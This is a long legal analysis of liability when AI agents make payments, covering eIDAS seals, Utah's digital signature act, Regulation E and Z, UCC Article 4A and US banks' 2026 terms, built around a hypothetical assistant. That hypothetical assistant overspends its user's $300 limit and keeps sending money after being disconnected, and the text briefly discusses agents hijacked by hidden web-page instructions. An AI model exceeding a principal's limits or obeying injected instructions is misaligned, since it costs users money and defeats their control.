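Under the EU's eIDAS regulation, the issuer of a "qualified" certificate, which meets the regulation's highest standard, must publish a revocation within 24 hours of receiving the request. The revocation takes effect on publication and is permanent, though some countries also allow temporary suspension. Signatures made before the revocation remain valid, because eIDAS requires the certificate to be valid at the time of signing. Only a human can be a signatory under eIDAS, so a company whose AI agent places orders would use an electronic seal, the equivalent for organizations.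 The same revocation rules apply to seals.

Suppose a company decides to retire its purchasing agent and, at 17:00 on Monday, asks the issuer to revoke the agent's seal certificate. At 10:00 on Tuesday, the agent seals an order for €8,000, and the supplier checks the certificate and finds it valid. The issuer publishes the revocation at 15:00 that day, which is within the limit. eIDAS lets the supplier presume that the order came from the company. If the supplier had no other warning, the company would probably have to honor the order under national agency law. If the company had phoned the supplier on Monday evening, the valid certificate would do little to help the supplier, which already knew that the agent's authority had ended.

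A seal made at 16:00 on Tuesday would fail the check. eIDAS requires issuers to provide the status of each certificate automatically and free of charge, so a supplier that didn't check the status would have trouble showing that it was reasonable to rely on the seal. But the exact time of a signature can be hard to prove, because someone who still has the key could set a computer's clock back and make a new signature look old. A careful supplier therefore also needs a time stamp from an independent service.

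### How Utah divided the losses

In March 1995, Utah adopted what the National Notary Association's *UT Senate Bill 20* calls a first-of-its-kind statute on digital signatures. The legislature revised it heavily a year later. It was unusual in spelling out who would bear the loss at each stage of a signature's life, as Biddle's account of the revised act shows:

- The signer had to take reasonable care to keep her private key secret. The duty paused while her certificate was suspended and ended on notice of its revocation.
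- The certifier had to act promptly on a valid request to revoke and publish a notice immediately. If it had met the act's requirements, it owed nothing for a loss caused by a forged signature. If it had certified a false fact that it should have checked, it owed at most a sum stated in the certificate, and nothing for lost profits.
- The repository, the online database that listed revocations, was liable for failing to publish one only if more than one business day had passed since it received notice.
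- The recipient bore the risk of forgery if relying on the signature was unreasonable in the circumstances.

Suppose a thief copies a signer's key and the signer reports it. The repository receives the notice of revocation at 16:00 on Friday but doesn't publish it. On Saturday, a dealer checks the database, finds no revocation, and accepts a forged order for $50,000. The repository owes the dealer nothing, because its grace period runs until Monday afternoon. If the dealer had checked on Tuesday instead and the repository still hadn't published the notice, the dealer could have recovered at most the sum stated in the certificate, perhaps $10,000. The dealer would have borne the rest of the loss unless the signer had been careless with the key.

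Courts also had to presume that a signature matching a valid certificate was the signer's, that she had intended to sign, and that the recipient had no notice of a problem, so she had to prove otherwise. Biddle, then a law student, objected that the act exposed consumers to potentially unlimited losses, far more than they risked with a stolen credit card, but capped what certifiers owed. The criticism seems fair for consumers, who are usually less able to protect a key than certifiers are to secure their systems.

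One provision would suit AI agents well. Anyone who accepted a certificate for someone else had to certify personally that she had authority to do so and that adequate safeguards would stop her from signing beyond the limits of her authority. An AI provider that obtained a signing certificate for a customer's agent would have had to certify both.

The Utah Legislature's *Amendments to Digital Signature Act* (2000) made the state's duty to act as a certification authority optional. A bill signed on March 10, 2006, repealed the whole Digital Signature Act from May 1 of that year. According to the National Notary Association, the act was repealed because newer state and federal laws accepted electronic signatures of any kind, which left Utah unusual in its commitment to a single technology, and because that technology had never become popular there. Neither reason concerns how the act divided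 losses, so later lawmakers can learn more from the repeal about the danger of writing one technology into a statute than about whether certifiers or recipients should pay when a revocation arrives late.

### Whether Maya owes the merchant in transaction D

In transaction D, a shop received Maya's e-mail before it shipped the assistant's $150 order. The contract question depends mainly on whether the shop had accepted the order before the e-mail arrived. Under many online shops' terms, an order is an offer that the shop accepts only when it ships. If the terms don't cover acceptance, US sales law generally lets a seller accept an order for prompt shipment by promising to ship or by shipping.

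| When the shop accepted the order | Does Maya have a contract with the shop? |
|---|---|
| Before she disconnected the assistant | Probably yes. Transfer A had used up the monthly limit, but the shop didn't know about the limit |
| After she disconnected it, but before her e-mail arrived | Probably yes, if her own conduct had led the shop to believe that the order was hers |
| After her e-mail arrived, including by shipping | No |

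If the shop accepts orders by shipping them, Maya owes it nothing, whether the assistant placed the order on Monday morning or Tuesday morning. The order was only an offer until the shop accepted it, and her e-mail withdrew the offer. This assumes that the e-mail was clear enough. "I've stopped using my AI assistant; please cancel anything it has ordered and refuse new orders until I confirm them" would be, especially if it came from the address on her account, but "I'm having trouble with an app" would not. If the shop suspected the message was fake, it could have held the parcel and asked her.

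An earlier acceptance would not necessarily make Maya liable for the full $150. She would have broken the contract by refusing the lamp before it shipped, but the shop could normally have sold it to somebody else. US sales law would then usually limit the shop's claim to its lost profit or the fall in the lamp's value, plus some expenses. In the UK and the EU, a consumer can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days of delivery, even if an AI agent placed the order. Card rules separately determine whether Maya's card issuer must reverse the charge.

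Maya could still lose her advantage if she keeps the lamp and uses it, because the shop can then argue that she ratified the order, meaning that she approved it after the fact. She should promptly tell the shop that she doesn't want the lamp, leave it in its box, and follow any reasonable instructions for returning it.

Now suppose the shop never opened her e-mail. If she sent it on Monday at 15:00 to the shop's address for order problems, and the parcel left at 11:00 on Tuesday, she should probably still win. The message reached an address the shop had chosen for that purpose, and a shop that takes orders overnight should have a routine for catching cancellations before the next day's shipments. Her case would be much weaker if the parcel had left at 15:10 on Monday, because even a well-run shop might need more than ten minutes to stop a shipment. If she had replied to a "no-reply" address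 that warned customers nobody reads it, the shop would have had no notice. It could then hold her to the order if her earlier conduct had given it good reason to believe the order was hers.

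## US payment rules: who pays before and after the bank is told

Whether Maya owes the shop for order D depends mostly on what the shop knew. For transfers A, B and C, the timing of her notice to the bank mostly determines whether she recovers the money from it, because federal law treats transfers before and after notice very differently.

The rules vary with the kind of payment. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it, cover electronic transfers from personal bank accounts, including debit card payments. The Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z cover credit cards. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted, is the main law for business accounts. None of these laws mentions AI agents.

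### What counts as an unauthorized transfer

Federal regulations, as published in the eCFR, define a transfer as unauthorized if someone other than the customer initiates it without actual authority and the customer receives no benefit from it. Because the test is actual authority, a bank can't defend a transfer just by showing that the agent seemed to have permission.

The benefit test can defeat a seemingly strong claim. If transfer A paid Maya's own electricity bill, it wasn't unauthorized, even though it exceeded her $300 limit. *New Reg E Liability* (Lande, 2026), a bank lawyer's commentary, raises the same issue for a customer whose AI agent uses her debit card to buy 260 chicken nuggets. The outcomes below assume that A, B and C gave Maya no benefit.

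Her bank might also argue that the assistant lacked authority only for the last $100 of transfer A. But the definition applies to whole transfers, and Maya never permitted one of $400.

### The exception for someone the customer gave access to

Regulation E does not treat a transfer as unauthorized if the customer gave the person who made it an "access device." This exclusion ends once the customer notifies the bank that transfers by that person are no longer authorized.

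The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes official interpretations of the regulation. Its *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* lists debit cards, PINs and other means of initiating a transfer as access devices, which would cover an online-banking password. If a customer gives an access device to someone, such as a relative or co-worker, who then exceeds the authority she granted, she is "fully liable" until she notifies the bank. This wording matters in a dispute because banks that follow the interpretations in good faith have a defense under the act.

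Suppose a woman lends her brother her debit card and PIN so that he can withdraw $40, and he withdraws $600. She must pay the whole $600, because the withdrawal counts as authorized and the usual limits on a customer's loss cover only unauthorized transfers. The bank had no way to know that she had agreed to only $40. She chose whom to trust, and could have called the bank if she had changed her mind.

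Telling the agent is therefore not enough. Maya ended the assistant's actual authority when she pressed "disconnect" at noon, but the exception lasted until she told the bank at 13:00. Transfer B went out between those times, while the exception still applied.

### Liability limits and how to give notice

If a transfer is unauthorized, the customer's loss depends on how quickly she reports it. The eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* sets these limits:

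| When she tells the bank | The most she can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning that the access device was lost or stolen | $50 |
| After those two business days | $500 |
| More than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing an unauthorized transfer | The amounts above, plus every later transfer, without limit, that the bank proves a report within 60 days would have prevented |

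The $500 is a maximum, and a customer may owe less. Suppose a customer learns on Monday that a thief has her debit card. The thief takes $200 on Tuesday and $300 on Friday, and the customer calls the bank the following Monday. She owes $50 for the first two business days. If the bank proves that a call by Wednesday night would have prevented Friday's loss, she also owes that $300, for a total of $350. If the thief had taken $700 on Friday, she would have owed at most $500, instead of $750.

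These limits don't fit AI agents well. Maya's password was neither lost nor stolen, so she could argue that the two-day period never started and that she owes nothing if she reports within the 60 days. Even if the period started with transfer A at 09:00 on Monday, she told the bank four hours later, so she would owe at most $50 for A and B together, as a related series.

The customer can notify the bank in person, by phone or in writing. Notice counts once she has taken reasonable steps to give the bank the relevant information, even if no particular employee receives it, and a letter counts when she mails it. Under the CFPB's interpretation, notice is also effective outside business hours. These provisions give the bank no extra time to pass the message along, whereas the Commercial Code allows time for an organization's ordinary routines.

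That matters for transfer C, because Maya called at 13:00 and the bank sent the $900 two hours later. Even if the bank couldn't tell the assistant's transfers from Maya's because the assistant was signing in as her, it could have suspended her login. Her failure to change the password wouldn't make her bear the loss, because the official interpretations don't let banks use a customer's negligence to increase her liability. She would weaken her position only if she gave the assistant access again, for example by accepting a prompt to reconnect.

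The message should match the exception's wording, as in "Transfers by this company's assistant, or by anything acting for it, are no longer authorized." The phrase "anything acting for it" also covers a sub-agent whose name Maya doesn't know.

### Whether an AI agent is a "person" with access

Banks have a straightforward argument for applying the exception to AI agents. Regulation E defines a person to include organizations, so a court doesn't have to decide whether software is a person. Maya gave her login to the provider's app, the provider stored it, and the provider's queue sent transfer B. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, by the law firm Goodwin, treats the dispute between customer and bank as "largely settled." On the firm's reading, customers who share their credentials with a human or an AI agent must bear the resulting payments, unless the bank had notice of a revocation or broke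 its own security procedures.

The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) calls the exception's application to AI agents "unclear, at best," even though the trade group's member banks would gain from a broad exception. The paper followed a two-day symposium with banks, technology companies, regulators and consumer advocates.

Maya's best argument is that an agent differs from the relative or co-worker in the official interpretation's examples. A customer can judge the character of such a person, who also understands what "at most $300" means. Maya gave her password to a program, and no employee of the provider decided to send $400. People routinely type passwords into browsers and password managers without thinking they have given the makers of those programs permission to use their accounts. The argument is stronger for an agent that runs on the customer's own computer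 and never sends the password to its provider.

However, this argument could leave her worse off. The word "person" appears in the basic definition of an unauthorized transfer as well as in the exception. If the assistant is only her tool, and its provider did nothing, then no person other than Maya initiated the transfers. They wouldn't be unauthorized, and she would have no protection even for transfer C. A bank could cite the Ninth Circuit's ruling that Perplexity's shopping assistant was only a tool. The court limited that holding to a different statute, but its reasoning easily applies here too.

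To avoid this problem, Maya would have to show that the provider initiated the transfers but never received her access device in the sense the exception requires. That is hard when the provider asked for her login and stored it. She would have a better case if the bank had issued an access token to the provider, because she could argue that the bank supplied the credential. The bank would answer that it did so only because she approved the connection.

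The banks' reading therefore seems more likely for transfers A and B. Maya has a strong case on transfer C, because by then she had dismissed the assistant and told the bank, and the transfer came from a service she no longer wanted. If she were unprotected even after calling the bank, the notice provision would be worthless to anyone who uses an AI agent.

### When someone hijacks the agent

The exception doesn't protect a bank when someone obtained the access device from the customer through fraud or robbery. The CFPB's interpretation treats those transfers as unauthorized, so the ordinary limits apply. In June 2021 the CFPB also issued answers to common questions, listed in its *Electronic Fund Transfers*, that cover customers whom a third party tricks into providing account information. *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E*, by Federal Reserve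 specialist Benton (2025), still cites the CFPB's answers on error resolution.

If a thief breaks into a provider's servers, copies a customer's bank password and uses it to transfer money, the limits on the customer's liability should apply, because the thief made the transfer and the customer never gave the thief the password.

Prompt injection is harder to classify. The agent sends the money with a password the customer supplied willingly, and the outsider who hid the instructions never obtains the password. A bank would compare the agent to a son who borrows his mother's debit card and pays a con man. The exception applies there because the mother gave her son the card and he made the payment himself.

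The customer would answer that the outsider initiated the transfer and merely used the agent to do it. That fairly describes an attack in which the hidden text dictates the payee and the amount. It is less convincing if the page contained a misleading advertisement and the agent made a poor choice. The Consumer Bankers Association lists compromised agents among its open questions.

Lande suggests another fraud argument, this one against the provider. A customer might say she handed over her card details on the false premise that the agent wouldn't buy 260 of anything. Fraud normally requires a knowingly or recklessly false statement, so an ordinary malfunction wouldn't be enough. A provider that advertised an enforced $300 limit, knowing its software had none, would be much more exposed. Maya typed her limit as an instruction, and nothing suggests her provider promised to enforce it.

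### Stopping payments that recur

A customer has a separate right to stop "preauthorized" transfers, which recur at regular intervals without further action from her. Under Regulation E, she must tell the bank at least three business days before the scheduled date. If she does this by phone, the bank may require written confirmation within 14 days, and the order lapses if she doesn't provide it.

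Suppose an agent signs its principal up for a gym that debits her account on the 15th of each month. If the 15th is a Friday, she should call her bank by Tuesday to stop that debit. If she tells the bank that she has withdrawn the gym's authorization, the official interpretations require the bank to block all the gym's future debits of that kind, although the bank may ask for a copy of the withdrawal notice she sent the gym.

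This right wouldn't have stopped transfer B, a single queued payment. It also doesn't cover an agent that decides each month which bills to pay and sends the money itself, because each payment needs a new action. For these payments, the customer should use the notice that ends the access exception, which has no three-day waiting period.

### How the bank must investigate

Telling the bank that an agent has lost its authority protects the customer against later transfers. To recover earlier ones, she must also report an error. The bank must receive the report within 60 days after sending the statement that first showed the transfer. The CFPB's *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors* requires her to identify herself and her account, explain why she thinks there is an error and, as far as she can, give its type, date and amount. The bank may require her to use a particular phone number or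 address if it redirects customers who try another.

The bank then has 10 business days to decide. If it needs longer, it can take up to 45 days from her report, but only if it credits the disputed amount to her account within the first 10 business days and lets her use the money in the meantime. It may hold back up to $50 if it has reason to believe an unauthorized transfer occurred. The 45-day limit is 90 days for debit card purchases, transfers initiated abroad and new accounts. On a new account, the bank has 20 business days instead of 10.

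Suppose Maya reported all three transfers on Monday evening. If there were no holidays, her bank would have until the Monday two weeks later to decide or to credit her with $1,550, less the $50 it may hold back. It couldn't postpone its investigation until she sent a signed statement or, as Benton explains, filed a police report. If the bank found an error, it would have to correct it within one business day. If it found none, it would have to explain why in writing and give her the documents it relied on if she asked.

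A customer may be unable to use a temporary credit. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), which represents low-income clients, told members of Congress that some banks had frozen customers' credited money, or their whole accounts, within hours.

The bank has the burden of proving that a transfer was authorized. This should help customers who use AI agents, because PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized. But under the exception, the bank doesn't have to reconstruct Maya's instructions if it can show that she gave the provider her login, and her own complaint will probably say so. She shouldn't leave that out, since a transfer that a customer makes with fraudulent intent doesn't count as unauthorized either. She should also state clearly when she called,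 because the time of the call is her best evidence on transfer C.

### Contract terms can't remove these rights

The U.S. Code's *§1693l. Waiver of rights* (2024) bars any agreement between a consumer and "any other person" from waiving a right that the Electronic Fund Transfer Act gives her. An agreement may give her more protection than the act does, and she may give up a claim as part of settling a dispute. If Maya's bank offered her $300 "in full settlement" of all three transfers, she should therefore compare the offer with the $900 she could probably recover for transfer C alone.

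PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) reports that some banks now tell customers they are responsible for what their AI agents do. Where the access exception already applies, such a term adds little to the customer's liability to the bank. It can't make her pay for transfers that are unauthorized under the act, including those an agent makes after she has told the bank to stop accepting its transfers. A bank also can't widen the exception by declaring in its terms that every AI agent is a person to whom the customer gave access. A court would have to decide whether an agent counts as one under the act.

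The ban also covers agent providers, because their terms of service are agreements between a consumer and another person. A clause in which Maya promised never to dispute the assistant's payments with her bank would not affect her rights under the act.

### What Maya recovers for A, B and C

| How a court treats the assistant | Maya's loss on A and B | Maya's loss on C | Bank's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
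| The provider is a person to whom she gave access | $650 | Nothing | $900 |
| The provider initiated the transfers without authority, and the exception doesn't apply | At most $50 | Nothing | At least $1,500 |
| The assistant is her own tool, so nobody else initiated the transfers | $650 | $900 | Nothing |

The first outcome is the most likely. On that reading, the delay between noon and 13:00 cost Maya $250. If she had called the bank when she pressed "disconnect," transfer B would have come after notice, and the bank would have had to cover it. Calling then would not have saved her the $400 in transfer A, because the assistant had already sent it.

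Maya may also have a claim against the provider under the same law. Regulation E's definition of a financial institution, which Benton quotes, includes anyone who issues a customer an access device and agrees to provide her with electronic transfer services. If Maya signs in to the assistant's app with a password that the provider issued, and can order transfers there, the provider arguably meets that definition. She had told the provider at noon, so for this claim transfer B came half an hour after notice. Providers would reply that they offer general software, not a payment service, and that the customer's bank moves the money. Maya's claim would be strongest against a provider that advertises bill payment as a feature.

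### Credit cards and transaction D

Regulation Z limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorized use to $50 or the value the user obtained before the cardholder notified the card issuer, whichever is less. The issuer has to prove that the use was authorized. These rules resemble Regulation E's, but Regulation Z's test of authority is broader. Use of a card is authorized if the user had actual, implied or apparent authority, so a card issuer can rely on the appearance of authority in a way that a bank defending a transfer under Regulation E can't.

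In *Walker Bank & Trust v. Jones* (1983), the Utah Supreme Court held a wife liable for her husband's card charges even though she had told the bank that she would no longer honor them. He had kept a card in his own name on her account, and the court held that the charges weren't unauthorized because merchants could still reasonably think he had permission. The current official interpretations of Regulation Z are more favorable to cardholders. A cardholder who gives someone a card is liable if that person exceeds the permission, unless the cardholder has notified the issuer that the person may no longer use it.

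Those interpretations also treat card use as unauthorized when someone obtained the card, "or otherwise initiated the transaction," through fraud. Regulation E's wording is narrower, covering only fraud in obtaining the access device. So a customer whose agent follows hidden instructions on a web page would have a better argument that the payment was unauthorized if the agent used her credit card than if it used her bank login.

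Regulation Z also has a benefit test, and even a small benefit can defeat a cardholder's claim. The Consumer Bankers Association cites a Connecticut case about a cardholder who received $25 a month for letting another person use his account. He couldn't claim unauthorized use, even if a third person had made the charges. A customer who earned cash for letting an AI agent shop with her card might face the same objection.

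Maya's liability for transaction D depends on when the assistant placed the $150 order and whether the card issuer knew she had withdrawn the assistant's authority. If the bank she called on Monday also issued the card, and she mentioned the card during the call, an order placed afterward was unauthorized and she owes nothing for it. If the order came after she disconnected the assistant but before the issuer knew, the issuer could argue that she is liable for charges made by someone she gave the card to. She would answer that the assistant's actual authority had ended at noon, and that the shop couldn't have believed it still had authority when it shipped the lamp, because the shop had her e-mail. If she won that argument, she would owe at most $50, and nothing if the issuer had learned of the withdrawal before the lamp left the shop.

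An order placed before noon was probably authorized as far as the issuer is concerned, even though transfer A had used up the monthly limit. Maya can then rely on Regulation Z's billing-error rule, which doesn't depend on authority. It covers charges for goods that the buyer did not accept, or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. The issuer must receive her written notice within 60 days after sending the first statement showing the charge. Under the CFPB interpretation, she doesn't have to complain to the merchant first. She may withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates, which can take up to two billing cycles but no more than 90 days. As with the contract, keeping and using the lamp would undermine her claim.

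The issuer is unlikely to bear the $150. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* explains that issuers generally reimburse the cardholder first, then use the card network's chargeback process to pass the loss to the merchant's bank and ultimately to the merchant, unless the merchant can show proper authorization. Here, the shop has Maya's message withdrawing authorization in its inbox. Goodwin also expects merchants to bear most losses from disputes over goods that buyers didn't accept, and warns that some customers will use this rule when they just dislike what the agent chose. The card networks' zero-liability promises may also spare Maya the $50.

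If the assistant had used a debit card, Maya would have been worse off. Regulation E's list of errors doesn't include goods that the buyer rejected, and the money would already have left her account.

### Business accounts

The $50 limit doesn't apply when a company's AI agent sends money from the company's bank account. Goodwin explains that Article 4A lets a bank and its customer agree in advance on a security procedure, such as a password plus a code sent to a phone. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorized it. Goodwin says the same law governs wire transfers, including those from personal accounts.

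An AI agent can satisfy such a procedure without any authority. If it has the company's password and can read the codes in an employee's e-mail, the bank sees a correct sign-in and the company is usually bound. The company can avoid this result by proving that the payment came neither from anyone it had entrusted with payments nor from anyone who got the necessary information from a source under its control. Dismissing the agent doesn't by itself help the company, because Section 4A-203 refers to a person entrusted "at any time" and the agent's provider was entrusted with payments before the dismissal.

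An instruction to the bank does help. Section 4A-202 requires the bank to prove that it complied with any "written agreement or instruction of the customer" restricting the payments it may accept. The bank can disregard an instruction that conflicts with a written agreement or arrives too late to give the bank a reasonable opportunity to act. Because of the word "written," a phone call alone may not be enough.

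Suppose Maya's account had belonged to a small company, and the assistant had passed the agreed security checks each time. The company would probably have borne the $650 loss from A and B. If it had sent the bank a written instruction at 13:00 to refuse the assistant's payments, the bank would probably have borne transfer C, because two hours should be enough to suspend a login. If C had gone out at 13:05, the company would probably have borne that too, for a total of $1,550. The rules would have protected a consumer as soon as she notified the bank.

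Companies can reduce the risk with a written limit, such as a rule that the bank must phone a named employee before any payment over $200. That rule would have caught all three transfers. Under Article 4A, a bank's contract can't remove the customer's basic protections against unauthorized payments, but it can make them more generous. A company should also check its statements promptly, because it loses the right to object to a payment one year after the bank notifies it.

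### What regulators have said about AI agents

No US regulator appears to have stated publicly how the access exception applies to AI agents. In January 2026 the Consumer Bankers Association reported that federal regulators and most state regulators had issued no specific guidance on agents in consumer payments and had shown no intention of doing so soon. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that federal banking agencies then spent the year excluding such agents from their guidance, while state attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach.

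The National Consumer Law Center argues that existing protections apply whether or not a company uses AI, and wants lawmakers to monitor how those protections apply to agents. At a hearing described in the Office of Rep. Bill Foster's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026), a witness from the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, raised several questions for regulators and Congress. They included what happens when an agent makes a payment it wasn't authorized to make, and who the consumer is in that situation. Her testimony fits poorly with Goodwin's view that the matter is largely settled.

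Courts may be the first to decide who pays. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect agents' growing role in payments to test consumer protection law and lead to litigation. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* reported on December 7, 2026, that regulators were also examining whether lenders were unfairly trying to hold customers liable for AI agents.

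## US banks' terms on outside AI agents

In October 2026 the largest US banks began keeping outside AI agents out of customers' accounts. In November several banks told customers that they would be responsible for any agent they let in. Regulators were reportedly examining the banks' terms in December.

### What happened in autumn 2026

Meta launched a personal assistant called Muse in September, while other AI companies were adding tools for managing money. On October 22 the news site Axios reported that major banks had found outside agents operating inside customers' accounts. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, which covered the report a day later, called this activity "unauthorized." That word can mislead, because in many cases customers had given an agent their username and password, so the agent had the customer's permission but not the bank's. Only the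 customer's permission matters under Regulation E.

By then the three largest banks had announced restrictions. The dates below come from Albu (2026), *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, which draws on the Financial Times, and 송 (2026), *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*, a Korean news report that collects US coverage.

| Date in 2026 | What the bank did |
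|---|---|
| October 13 | News breaks that JPMorgan Chase is blocking outside agents such as Muse |
| October 14 | Bank of America says it is limiting agents' access to consumer deposits |
| By October 19 | Citi says it doesn't let outside agents log in or make transactions |
| October 27 | Bank of America asks customers not to share their passwords with AI assistants |
| Week of November 16 | Citi adds a clause on AI agents to its terms, and Citizens e-mails a warning to its customers |
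| November 18 | PNC changes its terms |
| November 24 | Wells Fargo's updated agreement takes effect |

The October restrictions differ by bank. JPMorgan is building its own protective tools and won't let outside agents operate in its systems until those tools are ready. Bank of America will keep its limits while it works out who is liable for payments an AI agent authorizes, and it wants a person to give approval before any money leaves an account. Citi still lets customers share read-only account data with certain open-banking services, which pass the data to other apps.

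A ban like this, if it worked, would have stopped transfers A, B and C. But Maya's assistant signs in with her own password, so her bank would first have to notice that she wasn't the one signing in. The November terms deal with agents that sign in despite the ban.

### Citi's clause, point by point

In November Citi (2026) added a Section H to the user agreement for its website and app. The section defines an AI agent very broadly, as any software that takes "autonomous, semi-autonomous, or non-autonomous action" for the customer or at her instruction. Read literally, this definition covers a password manager that fills in a login form when she clicks on it. The section exempts tools that Citi provides.

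Section H cautions customers against using outside agents but doesn't expressly forbid it. Another section requires customers to promise not to give their password to "any other person," and Citi's public position in October was that outside agents are not allowed to log in. A customer could reasonably be unsure whether using an agent breaks the rules or is merely unwise.

If a customer gives an agent her login anyway, Citi "will consider any access and actions taken by the agent as authorized by You." That includes actions based on a misreading of her instructions and payments beyond the limit she set. The sentence has no end date, so on its face it still applies after she dismisses the agent.

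If other people or other agents get the login from the agent, Citi will also treat whatever they do with it as authorized. Under this wording, if a thief stole the login in a data breach at the agent's provider, whatever the thief did with it would count as authorized by the customer.

Citi also disclaims any obligation "to investigate the authority or validity of any such actions," even when they conflict with the customer's prompts, and makes the customer responsible for monitoring the agent. A bank may understandably not want to read chat logs to work out what a customer meant, but Regulation E requires it to investigate when a customer reports an error, and a contract can't remove that duty. Section I also makes Citi's records "conclusive" unless there is substantial evidence to the contrary, but a contract can't override the rule that the bank has the burden of proof in a dispute over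 an unauthorized transfer.

Citi may limit or end an outside agent's access at any time without notice, so an agent that pays a customer's rent could lose access the day before the rent is due. The same right also helps a customer who has withdrawn her agent's permission. If a bank can detect agents and has reserved the right to block them, it will find it hard to argue that it couldn't stop her agent after she called.

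The customer is responsible for the agent's errors and excesses "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law." The sentence on leaked logins has no such exception, but this makes little legal difference because the federal ban on waivers applies whether or not a contract mentions it. Still, a customer who read only the sentence on leaks would probably conclude that she had no claim.

Much of this thinking predates today's AI agents. Citibank's *Agreement for Online Funds Transfers* (2024) treated a transfer request as authorized if it came with the right login and codes, "regardless of the identity of the individual who is actually accessing the website." Section H applies that position to software and states the consequences.

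### What happens when the customer withdraws access

Section H doesn't cover a customer who dismisses her agent, so she has to rely on the general rule in Section G, which requires her to notify Citi immediately if she believes her password is compromised "in any way." One of its examples is a transfer made without her permission. A dismissed agent that still has her password seems to fit the rule, but when she calls, she would do well to say both that the agent is no longer authorized and that it has her login. An ordinary e-mail would be a poor choice, because Citi's terms tell customers to use only its secure message service for electronic contact.

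She should also look for payments the agent has already scheduled inside Citi's own system, because blocking the agent doesn't cancel them. Citi lets a customer stop a scheduled bill payment by phone if she gives it a reasonable opportunity to act, but warns that stop requests "are not guaranteed." Under the 2024 transfer agreement, she can cancel most other transfers only before Citi carries them out. After that, Citi and the recipient's bank must both agree to return the money. International transfers are an exception, and consumers have a right to cancel them within 30 minutes.

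Wells Fargo has a clearer rule, at least for human helpers. Under the May 2026 version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026), a representative's transactions count as authorized, even those the customer "did not want or intend," until the customer tells the bank that the person no longer represents her and the bank has had a reasonable opportunity to act.

It is less clear whether this rule covers AI agents. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), the bank's summary of its November changes, lists outside AI tools under different sections from representatives. It warns that requests sent through such a tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you," and mentions the customer's responsibilities for managing the tool's access. The online outlet Startup Fortune, which 송 cites, reads the agreement as counting AI agents among the customer's representatives.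 If that is right, the agreement gives Wells Fargo customers a way to end an agent's authority, which Section H doesn't give Citi's customers.

Even then, Wells Fargo's agreement allows the bank a reasonable opportunity to act, which is less generous to customers than federal law. Suppose a customer calls the bank at 13:00 and her agent sends $900 at 13:05. Wells Fargo could argue that five minutes was too short. But Regulation E gives the bank no such grace period, and under the agreement, a law or regulation that provides otherwise takes precedence, so the bank should still bear the loss.

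Wells Fargo also lets customers appoint "delegates," each with a separate username and password, and restrict some of them to viewing the account. The customer can have a delegate removed without changing her own login. Banks could offer AI agents the same arrangement, which would solve several of the problems of sharing a password.

PNC and Citizens took much the same position as Citi, according to coverage that 송 summarizes, holding customers responsible for any outside agent they let into their accounts. The coverage mentions no procedure for withdrawing access. JPMorgan and Bank of America reportedly use blocks and warnings. Customers of all four banks can still rely on the federal rule that they stop being responsible for someone they gave access to once they tell the bank that person is no longer authorized.

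### Whether the terms can hold

An agreement can't waive a consumer's rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, so a clause like Citi's can make her liable only where the act already would. Her liability depends on who sent the money and when.

| Who sends the money | Who pays on a literal reading of Section H | Who probably pays under Regulation E |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, beyond its instructions (transfer A) | The customer | The customer |
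| The agent, after she dismisses it but before the bank knows (transfer B) | The customer | The customer |
| The agent, after the bank knows (transfer C) | The customer | The bank |
| A thief, with a login that leaked from the provider | The customer | The bank, apart from the customer's capped share |

Citi's clause probably changes little when an agent exceeds its instructions, because under Regulation E's access exception the customer already bears the loss until she notifies the bank.

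The clause is much weaker when a thief takes the money, because the customer never gave the thief her login. Suppose hackers copy a customer's bank password from her agent provider and take $2,000, and she reports the theft the next day. She would lose all $2,000 under Section H, but she should lose at most $50 under Regulation E.

Citi could answer that Section H waives nothing, because a customer who accepts the terms authorizes in advance whatever is done with a login she has shared, so no resulting transfer is unauthorized. This argument has some appeal, since people can grant broad authority. But actual authority depends on what the principal has conveyed to the agent. Section H is between the customer and her bank, so it conveys nothing to the agent, let alone to a thief she has never dealt with. It could at most support apparent authority, which isn't enough under Regulation E.

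Responsibility is harder to assign when a provider's assistant gives a customer's login to a sub-agent. If the sub-agent overspends while booking travel, the bank can argue that the sub-agent was working for the provider she chose. She can reply that she never allowed anyone to pass on her password. Her argument is stronger if the provider promised in its terms not to share the login, and weaker if it warned her there that other companies' agents might use it.

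The outlets in 송's collection of press commentary mostly discuss different cases, which makes them seem divided on whether the terms are valid. TechCity correctly notes that the official interpretation supports the banks when an agent exceeds its permission. Startup Fortune concentrates on stolen passwords, and is right that defining a thief's use of a password as the customer's own instruction is a large claim to make in a contract.

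Business customers have less protection, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act doesn't apply to business accounts. Citi's agreement, which also covers sole proprietors and some small businesses, makes a business responsible for unauthorized access by third parties who use its login. All customers also acknowledge that Citi's security procedures are "commercially reasonable," which is the test in Article 4A. A court decides whether the procedures meet that test, so the acknowledgment helps Citi but doesn't settle the question.

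An invalid term can still cost consumers money. A customer who reads that she has "authorized" a theft may never report it, and a bank employee who reads the same term may turn her away. She should report the error anyway and describe what happened in the regulation's language. If a thief took the money, she can truthfully say she did not give the thief access.

Maya's card order, transaction D, falls outside Section H. The section covers agents that use Citi's website or app, but her assistant gave a card number to a shop.

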